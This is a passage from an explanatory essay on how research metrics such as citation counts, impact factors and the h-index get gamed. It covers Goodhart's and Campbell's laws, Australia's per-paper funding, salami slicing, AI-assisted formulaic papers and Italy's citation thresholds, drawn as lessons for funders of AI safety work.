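# Lessons from research assessment reform for evaluating AI safety work

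## Why measures of research get gamed

Research assessment means judging research, or the people who do it, to allocate money, jobs and prestige. It determines whom a physics department hires and promotes, which grant proposals a foundation funds and, in some countries, how much public money each university receives. The obvious method is to have someone competent read the research, but for several decades universities and funders have also relied on numbers: how many papers a person has published, in which journals, and how often other papers cite them. Researchers respond to those numbers, sometimes by doing better work and sometimes by raising the numbers without improving the work. Funders of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research have to make the same kind of judgment, with much less history of their own to draw on.

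### The appeal of numbers

Reading applicants' papers takes far longer than looking up their citation counts. If 200 people apply for a post and each has written 30 papers, a committee that spends an hour on each paper will need 6,000 hours, about three years of one person's full-time work. Someone can look up citation counts for all 200 in a database in an afternoon. Eugene Garfield, who created the journal impact factor with Irving Sher, acknowledged in *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (2006) that evaluators would ideally read every article, but that most people lack the time and the verdicts of those who do read are hard to reconcile.

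Numbers also look impartial. A citation count is the same whoever looks it up, and a disappointed candidate can check it. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell made this case more strongly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether public programmes work. When a programme had more applicants than places, Campbell wanted administrators to admit people by lottery or strictly by score. He thought scoring was cheap and fairer than the usual practice, which he described as "incompetent and partisan judgement". He observed that administrators resisted because they like to be free to make exceptions, even to their own rules.

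A metric limits favouritism only if the people in charge have to follow it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that managers who can choose when to apply a metric may use it to hide the real reasons for their decisions.

Measures of research carry information, or nobody would have adopted them. *The Measurement Trap* (2025), a mathematician's otherwise pessimistic essay on academic metrics, grants that citations usually show that somebody is using the work, and that a young mathematician with strong publications has demonstrated real ability.

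### Citation count, impact factor, h-index

A citation count is the number of times other papers refer to a given paper or, added up, to all of a person's papers.

A journal's impact factor is the number of citations it receives in one year to anything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of substantive articles it published in those two years. Garfield reports that in 2004 *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, received 18,648 citations to material from 2002 and 2003. It had published 751 articles in those two years, so its impact factor was 18,648 / 751, or 24.8.

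A committee makes a mistake when it judges one of the 751 articles by the journal's average of 24.8 citations. Garfield reports that in most fields some 20% of articles may collect 80% of the citations. If *JAMA* fitted that pattern exactly, 150 of its articles would have averaged about 99 citations each and the other 601 about 6, both far from 24.8. Garfield called using a journal's average in place of an article's own citation count "rather dubious", but explained that grant agencies do it because looking up the citations of individual papers takes work and recent papers may not have had time to collect any.

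The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). A researcher has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. To find it, list the papers from most to least cited and go down the list for as long as the citations are at least as large as the rank. (People now do this for observatories too, as in *Introducing the H-Index in Telescope Statistics*.) Take a researcher with seven papers:

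| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 40 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The fifth paper has 5 citations, which is enough, but the sixth has 3, fewer than the 6 required, so h is 5. A colleague with the same total of 81 citations, spread as 70, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, has an h of only 3. Hirsch intended this, because one highly cited paper with many co-authors can inflate a total.

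The researcher in the table could raise h from 5 to 6 with one more citation to the fifth paper and three more to the sixth. If all four were self-citations, they would raise the total by 5% and h by 20%. Hirsch argued that self-citation generally distorts h less than it distorts the total, which is true when self-citations fall at random. He also saw that anyone trying to raise h would target the papers that were just short of counting towards it. His paper introducing the h-index also linked it to a career threshold. It suggested that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major American research university, "with large error bars", and cautioned against resting life-changing decisions on one number.

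### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell favoured scoring rules for admissions, but he also gave the best-known warning about them. The name "Campbell's law" now covers two statements that he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will damage the activity it is meant to monitor.

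Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but his examples are good. Officials in Chicago guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, since the votes determined who got jobs and power, while the census had until recently affected little. Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, could leave complaints unrecorded. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This made the statistic false and the justice worse, which is why Campbell needed two laws. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

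Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the British economist Charles Goodhart's paper among those from a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had been trying to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each had picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart remarked that any regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later encyclopedia entry in his own voice, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

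Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Writers often credit this sentence to Goodhart himself. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for students of open research, notes that Strathern was discussing examination results.

The two laws overlap, but the difference matters to funders. Under Goodhart's law, a number that used to predict something stops predicting it once someone uses it to make decisions, whether or not anybody cheats. Campbell's law is about how people behave, and it includes harm to the thing being measured. If only Goodhart is right about citation counts, funders lose a guide to who does good research, but if Campbell is also right, the research itself gets worse. Goodhart's entry adds a point that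 applies particularly to funders, which is that once an authority has announced a target, it wants to show that it hit the target and may ignore manipulation it notices.

### Choosing badly, and changing what people do

Much of what goes wrong with metrics doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, although the word "gaming" suggests that someone has. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the mechanisms involved.

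In the simplest case, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the highest scores means picking partly for luck. Suppose applicants' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the funder's score adds random error with the same standard deviation. An applicant who scores 80 has an expected quality of only 65, because half of those 30 extra points are, on average, error. This happens even when nobody behaves badly and the applicants don't know that a score exists.

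Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, presents it as the easiest kind to beat, since the remedy is to "just use Bayes", which means discounting each score according to how noisy it is. Both seem partly right. After discounting, the funder expects 65, but if every score is equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change and the same people win. Discounting helps more when some scores are noisier than others. An applicant who scores 76 on a measure with half the error has an expected quality of about 71, and is the better choice.

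Selection can also fail at extreme values of a measure, where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds (extremal Goodhart). Among researchers who publish between one and four papers a year, those who publish more may well do more good work. Someone who publishes sixty a year is probably doing something else, perhaps running a very large laboratory or putting their name to other people's papers, so the pattern among ordinary researchers can't be used to judge their work.

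The remaining mechanisms involve a change in behaviour. In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. The students then ask more questions without learning more. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims act on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category. Notorious ways of gaming academic metrics, such as splitting one study into several papers or trading citations with friends, also belong here.

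*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the regressional case doesn't resemble anything the original law was about. That is fair as history, since Goodhart was describing what happened after central banks began using a measure to set policy. But a funder has to deal with both noise and gaming, and they need different remedies. Keeping the criteria secret, one of the options Manheim discusses, makes gaming harder but doesn't reduce noise. A more precise measure reduces noise, but applicants who know the measure can still game it.

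El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing too hard on an imperfect measure is useless, from a strong law, under which it damages the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A long tail makes the strong law more likely to apply. Citation counts have long tails, but a funder can't conclude from that alone that the gap between citations and worth has one too.

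### Rewarding one task when the job has two

So far this section has treated the measure as a poor proxy for a single goal, but research has many parts, and some of them can't be counted. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this situation, partly to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

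A researcher can be in the same position as the teacher. She divides her effort between writing papers, which her funder can count, and checking her results, which it can't see. On a flat salary, she puts 4 units of effort into each because she cares about both. The funder then offers a bonus for each paper. Each increase in the bonus leads her to put 2 more units into writing and 1 fewer into checking, because she will work longer hours, but only up to a point. We assume that the value of her research is writing multiplied by checking, because neither is worth anything without the other.

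| Bonus per paper | Writing | Checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 step | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 steps | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 steps | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 steps | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps. A large one destroys everything, and a funder who looked only at the writing column would see it triple.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, raising the bonus improves the research only while B₁ is larger than d × B₂. B₁ is the value of one more unit of writing, B₂ is the value of one more unit of checking, and d is the amount of checking that each extra unit of writing displaces (here, one half). At the start both values are 4, so the funder gains 4 and loses 2 from an extra unit of writing. After one step, another unit of writing is worth 3 and another unit of checking is worth 6, so the gain and the loss are both 3 and raising the bonus further doesn't help. The table leaves out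 the burden of longer hours on the researcher, and counting that would put the best bonus below a full step. The full formula also divides by a term that grows with the noise in the measure and with the researcher's dislike of risk, which makes the best bonus smaller still.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the researcher doesn't mind how she splits her time between writing and checking. Any bonus for papers, however small, will then lead her to spend all her time writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the research is worthless without checking, a fixed wage works better than any such bonus, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

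The case for weak incentives depends heavily on people doing some of the work unrewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this assumption openly, and it seems reasonable for most scientists, but a flat salary would get no work from someone who works only for a bonus. The result also reverses when the two tasks help each other. If careful checking makes papers quicker to write, or if referees reliably reject unchecked ones, rewarding papers also increases checking, and the funder should reward papers more strongly. So a weak incentive is best when the invisible work matters a lot, competes with the visible work for the same hours, and attracts some effort anyway. Finding out whether a particular field meets these conditions requires evidence from outside the model. The paper's supporting evidence comes from business. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead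 of using independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

### Outputs, outcomes and AI safety

Outputs are the things researchers produce, such as papers, datasets, software tools, reports and posts. An outcome is a change in the world that the research brings about, such as a safer model or a changed policy. Citations are not outcomes, because they show only that other researchers noticed the work. In medicine, a funder who waits long enough can often see the outcome, such as whether patients on a new drug live longer. Manheim warns that when outcomes take too long to appear, the intermediate results a funder can see may have an unknown relation to the goal, which makes any metric built on them "potentially incoherent".

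AI safety research is an extreme case of this. It tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, to detect when they don't, and to limit the damage when they fail. Foundations, specialised grant-making funds, individual donors and public bodies pay for it, and AI companies employ their own safety researchers. They want fewer AI disasters, the worst of which would be human extinction, but nobody can count the disasters that research prevents. Suppose a research programme halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without one rises from about 90% to about 95%, so a funder who saw no catastrophe in a decade would have learned almost nothing about whether the programme worked, and would have had to decide whether to renew its grants several times by then. Researchers can study the danger in simplified models instead of waiting, but it isn't obvious which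 models would be informative, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines that problem. Smaller AI failures do occur, and funders can count those, but research that prevents them may not prevent the large ones.

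## Paying universities per paper: Australia and salami slicing

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a bonus for papers can draw effort away from work the funder can't count. From the mid-1990s, Australia paid universities across the country a bonus for papers in every subject. Output rose quickly, and analysts still disagree about whether quality fell.

### What a paper was worth

Australian universities received public money for research in two ways. Research councils paid for particular projects after peer review. The government also gave each university a block grant and earmarked about 5% of it for research and research training. From the early 1990s, it divided that part among universities by formula. According to Linda Butler's *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004), the formula at first depended only on how much outside money a university had won,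 and in 1995 the government added postgraduate students and publications.

In 1996 publications had a weight of 12.5% in the main scheme. Together with a smaller weight in the schemes for postgraduate awards, this distributed A$32.1 million across 42,259 publication units, so a university received A$761 for each unit. After an audit, the government cut the eligible types of publication from 22 to four. A book counted as five units, while a book chapter, a refereed journal article and a refereed conference paper counted as one each. Because there were fewer units to pay for, the payment per unit rose to A$1,089 by 2000. By 2002 the government was distributing far more of its research money by formula, and a journal article earned its university A$3,307.

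Peer review was the only test of quality. A university had to prove that a journal used peer review, unless the journal was indexed by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), which produced the main citation databases. An article in *Nature* earned a university as much money as one in the least-cited journal that ISI covered.

These were small sums for a university. In 1996 about an eighth of the earmarked 5% depended on publications, or roughly 0.6% of the block grant. But Butler reported in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, whose publications had earned it. Technopolis Group, a research policy consultancy, observes that many national funding systems seem to change behaviour a great deal while moving little money, apparently because researchers care more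 about esteem and their careers than about their institution's income.

### Where the extra papers appeared

Butler's best-known article on the subject, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, also came out in 2003. It found that Australia's share of the papers in ISI's Science Citation Index had risen by 25% in a decade. *The performance of Australian science*, a Lab Online news item on an earlier book of Butler's, reports that the share rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% in the 1990s. Over part of the same period, Australia did worse on relative citation impact, which is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. Australia fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening.

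Butler's 2004 chapter shows which journals the growth happened in. She sorted the indexed journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited their articles, and re-sorted them for each five-year period. She then compared the universities' share of the papers in each group before and after the government started collecting publication counts in 1993.

| Journals by citation rate | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
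|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other reasons why universities might have published more. New universities had joined the system, but they accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, had no such formula, and their output didn't turn upwards when the universities' did. This comparison is her best evidence, because anything that affected all of Australian science should have raised their output too.

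Of the 24 universities whose output grew faster in the later period, 15 grew most in the bottom quarter. But James Cook University grew most in the top quarter, and physicists increased their share of the top quarter by 42%, more than any other field.

A university system can publish more in every group of journals and still see its average citations per paper fall. Suppose the universities start with 100 papers in each quarter of journals, and that papers in the four quarters average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. They have 400 papers and 1,500 citations, or 3.75 per paper. After growth at Butler's rates, they have 598 papers and 1,994 citations, or 3.33 per paper. Total citations rise by a third, but the average falls by 11%. Some people who saw Butler's figures called them good news because Australia was also publishing more in the best journals. Butler replied that the government had meant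 the formula to reward quality, and publication counts don't measure quality.

### Did quality suffer?

For more than a decade, people cited Australia as the standard example of a perverse incentive. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) redid the analysis with a longer run of data and concluded that Butler was wrong. In their figures, Australia increased both its share of papers and its impact per paper after the formula came in. They reported hardly any decline even when they reconstructed Butler's own data. They argued that paying for output, if it affects quality at all, improves it.

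Timing is the weakest part of Butler's case. Australia's fall from sixth to tenth place was complete by 1993, the year the government began collecting publication data and two years before it paid for any publications. Lab Online's summary of Butler's book says that Australia lost the ground in the second half of the 1980s, and that its citation rate then rose in line with its publications. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications* (Purnell, 2019) reports Butler's 2017 reply that universities knew what was coming and had changed their behaviour well before the policy formally began. That could explain a change a year or two before the payments, but hardly one that was under way in 1988. Butler's original article also blamed a growing "culture of evaluation", which was wider than the formula, and compared two universities that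 had adopted different ways of managing research in the late 1980s. If that culture caused the fall in rank, the fall isn't evidence about payment per paper.

The case for improvement also has problems, because citation scores are relative and a country's score can rise when the rest of the database changes. Stahlschmidt and Hinze (2018), in *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point in national impact evaluation*, recalculated the scores of 24 OECD countries, including Australia, as if no Chinese papers existed. Most owed part of their score to the growth of Chinese publishing, a little in the 1990s and more later. Scores also rose over the two decades studied in nearly all 24 countries, whatever their funding rules, so a rise in Australia's score is weak evidence for its formula. *Australian research output in Economics & Business* (2017) similarly criticizes a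 report that presented Australia's growing output and citations as a success, and calls it a mistake to credit the funding system.

Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to reconcile the two camps. According to Gareev and Peker (2023) in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, Martin thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker then looked for both effects in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions that published more papers per researcher tended to have a smaller share of them in top-quarter journals, as Butler would expect, but their papers also tended to be cited more than is normal for their field, as her critics would expect. These are correlations across regions, so they don't show what paying per paper would do. They do make it less surprising that the two sides reached opposite conclusions, since one looked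 at journals and the other at citations.

Norway also pays universities for publications, but pays more for those in a higher tier of outlets, so comparing it with Australia could show whether a better formula avoids the problem. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, reports that Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared the two countries and found no shift towards lower-impact journals in Norway. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argue that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its conclusion.

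Two of Butler's findings still hold. Australian universities published much more once publications were going to earn them money, and the largest proportional growth was in the journals with the fewest citations. Neither her claim that the payments lowered the average impact of Australian research nor her critics' suggestion that they raised it has good support. Butler herself rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal is a bad paper, and nobody on either side read a sample of the papers to check their quality.

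In a ministerial discussion paper of June 1999, the Australian government had already said it seemed likely that the payments had increased the volume of publication "at the expense of quality", and proposed to drop them. The universities objected. The formula nominally distributed 10% of its main fund according to publications, but more than half the universities, particularly smaller ones, got more than 10% of their own allocation that way, and one got over 40%. The government gave in and kept the payments, and three years later each paper was worth about three times as much. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and verifying its list of publications cost more than it received for them.

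### Salami slicing

An academic who wants a longer publication list can do more research, choose outlets that accept papers more readily, or get more papers out of each piece of research. Purnell found an example of academics choosing easier outlets in Indonesia. Government guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics there to publish in internationally indexed sources but didn't distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker and easier to publish. The proportion of conference papers then rose far above the global norm, a pattern not seen in any other South East Asian country.

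Salami slicing means splitting one study into several papers. William Broad, a reporter for *Science*, popularized an earlier term in his article *The Publishing Game* (1981), the "least publishable unit", which is the smallest amount of material that a journal will accept as a paper. A researcher who has followed 400 patients for two years could write separate papers on blood pressure and cholesterol, on men and women, or on the results at six months and at two years.

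Splitting a study into several papers is often legitimate. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 and has led to thousands of papers, which nobody could sensibly combine. A trial's economists may need a paper of their own, and an urgent finding about safety shouldn't wait for the rest of the analysis. A useful test is whether a reader could judge one of the papers properly without seeing the others. The reader usually can if the papers address different questions and each mentions the rest. If they test one hypothesis on the same people with the same methods, and especially if they don't mention each other, someone who reads only one lacks information needed to judge it.

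When researchers split a study across several papers, a reader of one paper may not know how many outcomes they tested. Suppose the study measured 20 outcomes and the treatment did nothing. With the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one among the 20 is 64%. Someone who sees all 20 results in one paper can allow for that. If each of four papers reports five outcomes, a reader of any one of them will think the chance was 23%. Readers also lose time because every paper repeats the introduction and methods.

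Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, may count the same patients more than once. If they mistake four papers about the same 400 patients for four independent studies, they will think they have 1,600 patients and report a margin of error half as wide as it should be. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) measured the harm in a more extreme case, where researchers had republished results without saying so. The drug was ondansetron, which prevents vomiting after surgery. When each trial was counted once, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to spare one from vomiting. With the duplicates included, the figure appeared to be 4.9, which overstated the benefit by 23%. The trials that researchers had republished had more favourable results, so the duplicates biased the estimate as well as making it look more certain.

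Suppose our researcher can publish the study of 400 patients as one paper or as four, and 40 later papers will use it. If there is one paper, all 40 cite it. If there are four, each of the 40 cites only the part it needs, so each part gets 10 citations. The table shows how both choices score, including the effect on the researcher with seven papers and an h-index of 5 from the previous section.

| | One paper | Four papers |
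|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 4 |
| Total citations | 40 | 40 |
| h-index of a newcomer with no other papers | 1 | 4 |
| h-index of the researcher who started at 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Payment to the university at Australia's 2002 rate | A$3,307 | A$13,228 |

The research is identical in both columns, and total citations is the only score that doesn't change. Total citations would also rise if some of the later papers cited two or three of the parts. Splitting raises a researcher's h-index only while each part collects more citations than their current h, so a professor with an h-index of 20 would gain nothing from four papers with 10 citations each, but might gain from one paper with 40. Splitting therefore helps most early in a career, when committees are deciding whether to give someone a permanent job.

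Co-authorship multiplies the gain from splitting a study. Every author usually gets full credit, so one paper by four people adds four CV entries in total, and four papers add sixteen. Khan and Tozal (2025), in *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science*, propose giving full credit to the first two authors and steadily less to each one after that. This would discourage adding names but still reward splitting, because each new paper would give two authors full credit.

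Butler's figures can't show how much of Australia's growth in publications came from slicing. An extra paper in a low-impact journal could be a fragment of a larger study or a modest but complete study that its author would once have left unpublished.

### Papers from a template

The easiest dataset to split into many papers is one that someone else has already collected. NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, interviews and examines about 5,000 people a year and publishes the results for anyone to download. It covers hundreds of possible causes of ill health, from diet to blood chemistry, and a long list of illnesses. An author can pick one of each, run a standard regression and write a paper reporting that the two are associated, then change one variable and do it again.

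Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for papers of this type, each linking a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition, and found 341 from about a decade (*Explosion of formulaic research articles*, *PLOS Biology*).

| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Most illnesses have several causes that affect one another, so a paper that examines only one factor may attribute another factor's effect to it. Suchak and colleagues also found that some authors used only some years of the survey, or only some of the participants, without giving a reason. Authors who can choose the years freely can try different ones until they find an association.

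The third fault was that authors did not correct for the number of tests, which were spread across many groups who may never have heard of one another. With 100 factors and 50 conditions, there are 5,000 possible papers. If none of the associations were real, about 250 would still pass the usual 5% threshold, and authors would submit those. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests across 28 papers on depression, only about half of the associations were still statistically significant.

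The increase began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, companies that produce papers for sale, were using AI to write many of the papers. The yearly counts fit that explanation but don't show which authors used AI. Authors could have produced such papers in 2015 with a template and a downloaded spreadsheet, but AI saves them the work of filling in the template.

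### When papers become cheap to write

*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) describes published papers in which careless authors left chatbot text such as "regenerate response". Other papers contain "tortured phrases", which appear when someone disguises copied text with paraphrasing software. For example, "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". A scan of papers from the IEEE, a large engineering publisher, found 6,583 with such phrases. Subtler use of AI is hard to detect, and Besançon points out that much of it is harmless, as when researchers use a language model to improve their English.

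arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, has tried to limit numbers instead of detecting AI. Its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October 2026 it allowed each submitter two papers a month, a rule that its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions had risen anyway, to a record 42,152 in October.

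One month is too short to judge the cap, and October's total might have been higher without it. But there are reasons to expect a limited effect. The cap doesn't restrict people who post one or two papers a month, however thin, and the number of such people can grow. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so four co-authors who take turns can post eight papers a month between them. For researchers who reach the cap, it reverses the incentive to slice, because they do better to put more into each of their two papers. The UK's Research Excellence Framework has a similar effect because it limits the number of outputs a university can submit.

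When a funder pays per paper, AI that speeds up writing has the same effect as raising the payment. At Australia's 2002 rate, a paper that took 200 hours to write earned its university about A$17 per hour of work. If AI cuts the time to 20 hours, the same paper earns A$165 per hour. Checking the results may take as long as before, so an hour spent checking would earn the university less than an hour spent writing another paper.

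When papers are easier to produce, each one is also weaker evidence of good research, even where AI helps good researchers too. A hypothetical field might publish 1,000 papers a year, of which 800 are sound and 200 are thin. If AI raises the number of sound papers by half, to 1,200, and the number of thin ones tenfold, to 2,000, the field produces more good research, but the chance that any given paper is sound drops from 80% to under 40%. Anyone trying to identify the sound papers then has 3,200 to read instead of 1,000.

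The same reasoning applies to datasets, software packages, reports and blog posts, since AI makes all of them easier to produce. Counting citations instead of papers helps less than it might seem, because every new paper comes with a reference list. If the 2,000 thin papers in the example each cite 40 others, they add 80,000 citations a year to the field, even if nobody buys citations.

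## Citation targets, cartels and h-index manipulation

Australia's formula ignored citations, but under a 2010 law, Italian scientists need enough citations before they can become professors. Researchers have argued for years about whether Italian scientists responded by citing themselves and their friends.

### Italy's thresholds

Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) recount in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* that the word *concorso*, a public competition for a post, had become notorious abroad for favouritism and nepotism in Italian university appointments. Successive governments had changed the rules with little success. A 2010 law introduced numerical criteria and required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to first obtain a national certificate, the National Scientific Habilitation. The first call, in 2012, drew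 59,148 applications.

In the sciences, medicine and engineering, a new agency called ANVUR scored each candidate on journal articles, citations and h-index, adjusted for length of career. The threshold for each score was initially the median among people who already held the rank. A candidate had to beat two of the three thresholds before a committee of five made the final decision, with some exceptions in the first round. Two of the scores depended on citations, including self-citations, so nobody could normally qualify on articles alone. In law, the humanities and most of the social sciences, ANVUR counted books and articles instead.

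Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for citation gaming in national figures. If two researchers in Italy who have never written a paper together agree to cite each other, neither one's self-citation rate will change, but a larger share of Italy's citations will come from Italy. They called this share "inwardness" and defined it as the number of citations a country's papers receive from papers with at least one author in that country, divided by all the citations they receive. They calculated it for papers published from 2000 to 2016 in the eleven G10 countries.

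| Country | Change in inwardness, 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Change, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1.8 | +8.3 |
| Germany | +1.7 | +5.5 |
| United Kingdom | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| France | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| United States | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Average of all eleven | +1.2 | +4.0 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6%, the sixth highest in the group, to 30.7%, second only to the United States. In the later period, it rose faster than any other country's in 23 of 27 subject areas. A follow-up, *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, again found that Italy was the only G10 country with an anomalous trend.

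### Did the thresholds cause it?

Italy's line began to rise around 2010, but the government published the criteria only in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues explain this gap well. Their data use the publication year of the cited paper, and someone who wants more citations in 2013 will naturally cite papers from 2010 or 2011.

Abramo and colleagues object to the measure. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, every later American paper that cites it adds to Italy's inwardness, even if no Italian worked on the later paper. This would matter if Italians had started working with foreigners much more, but Baccini and colleagues found that Italy's rate of international collaboration stayed among the lowest in Europe. Narrower research interests would also lead Italians to cite one another more. Baccini and colleagues had no data on this, but they thought it implausible that researchers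 in nearly every field had narrowed their interests at once.

A harder problem is that the 23 subject areas include the arts and humanities, the social sciences and economics, where the thresholds didn't use citations. Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *The practice of self-citations*, which examined 35,673 articles by people who applied in 2012. Self-citations per article rose after that year in 21 of 24 disciplines, with the largest rise, from 1.7 to 4.3, in the arts and humanities. Peroni and colleagues suggest that the habit spread from the sciences. It's also possible that something other than the thresholds raised self-citation across fields. The sample in the arts and humanities was small, and both studies sorted papers by the subject of the journal, so some of the authors may have been scientists who did need citations. When Peroni and colleagues compared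 the later figures with the trend before 2012, they saw a clearer link to the new rules in only ten disciplines.

The best evidence on individuals comes from Abramo and colleagues, who followed 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds. These professors cited their own recent work 1.74 times per paper in 2008–2012 and 2.00 times in 2013–2017. Part of the increase is expected, because people who have written more papers have more to cite. After adjusting for this, co-authors and the range of each professor's topics, Abramo and colleagues estimated the rise at 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation in every six papers.

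| Position after the first round | Change in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified for promotion | +15.0% |
| Full professors | +9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified | +4.2% |
| Associate professors who had qualified | +3.3% |

The people who still needed citations increased their self-citation most, as one would expect if the thresholds were responsible. But full professors, who had no promotion left to seek, increased theirs more than either group that had qualified. (Some may have wanted seats on the committees, whose members also had to pass thresholds.) Before the reform, those who went on to qualify already cited themselves 10% to 13% more than full professors did, and the rest about 12% less. Self-citations helped people qualify, so the first round partly sorted candidates by how much they had been citing themselves, and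 the self-citation rates of groups sorted that way tend to converge afterwards. There was also no foreign comparison group.

About 41% of professors did not increase their self-citation at all, and only 22 out of 14,259 showed a wildly abnormal rise. D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, concluded that there was no significant problem among the world's 100,000 or so most-cited scientists. But in their own data, about 2.1% of the Italians on that list had cited themselves at least as often as everyone else had cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in the five other countries they examined. Scientists on the list are also the least likely to worry about reaching a median.

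Self-citation on this scale can't account for all of Italy's inwardness. Abramo and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian scientists in which self-citations made up 11% or 21% of all citations, depending on whether citations by co-authors count. If Italy was similar, a 15% increase in self-citations, the rise before any adjustment, would add between 1 and 2.5 points to its inwardness, which rose by over 4 points more than the average. Citation clubs could explain the rest, but Baccini and colleagues inferred that clubs existed by ruling out other explanations and did not identify any. The thresholds probably made Italian scientists cite themselves a little more, but it is much less certain that they also made them trade citations with colleagues.

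### How a citation cartel works

ANVUR could have left self-citations out of its scores, as D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommended. That would not stop a citation cartel, whose members cite one another.

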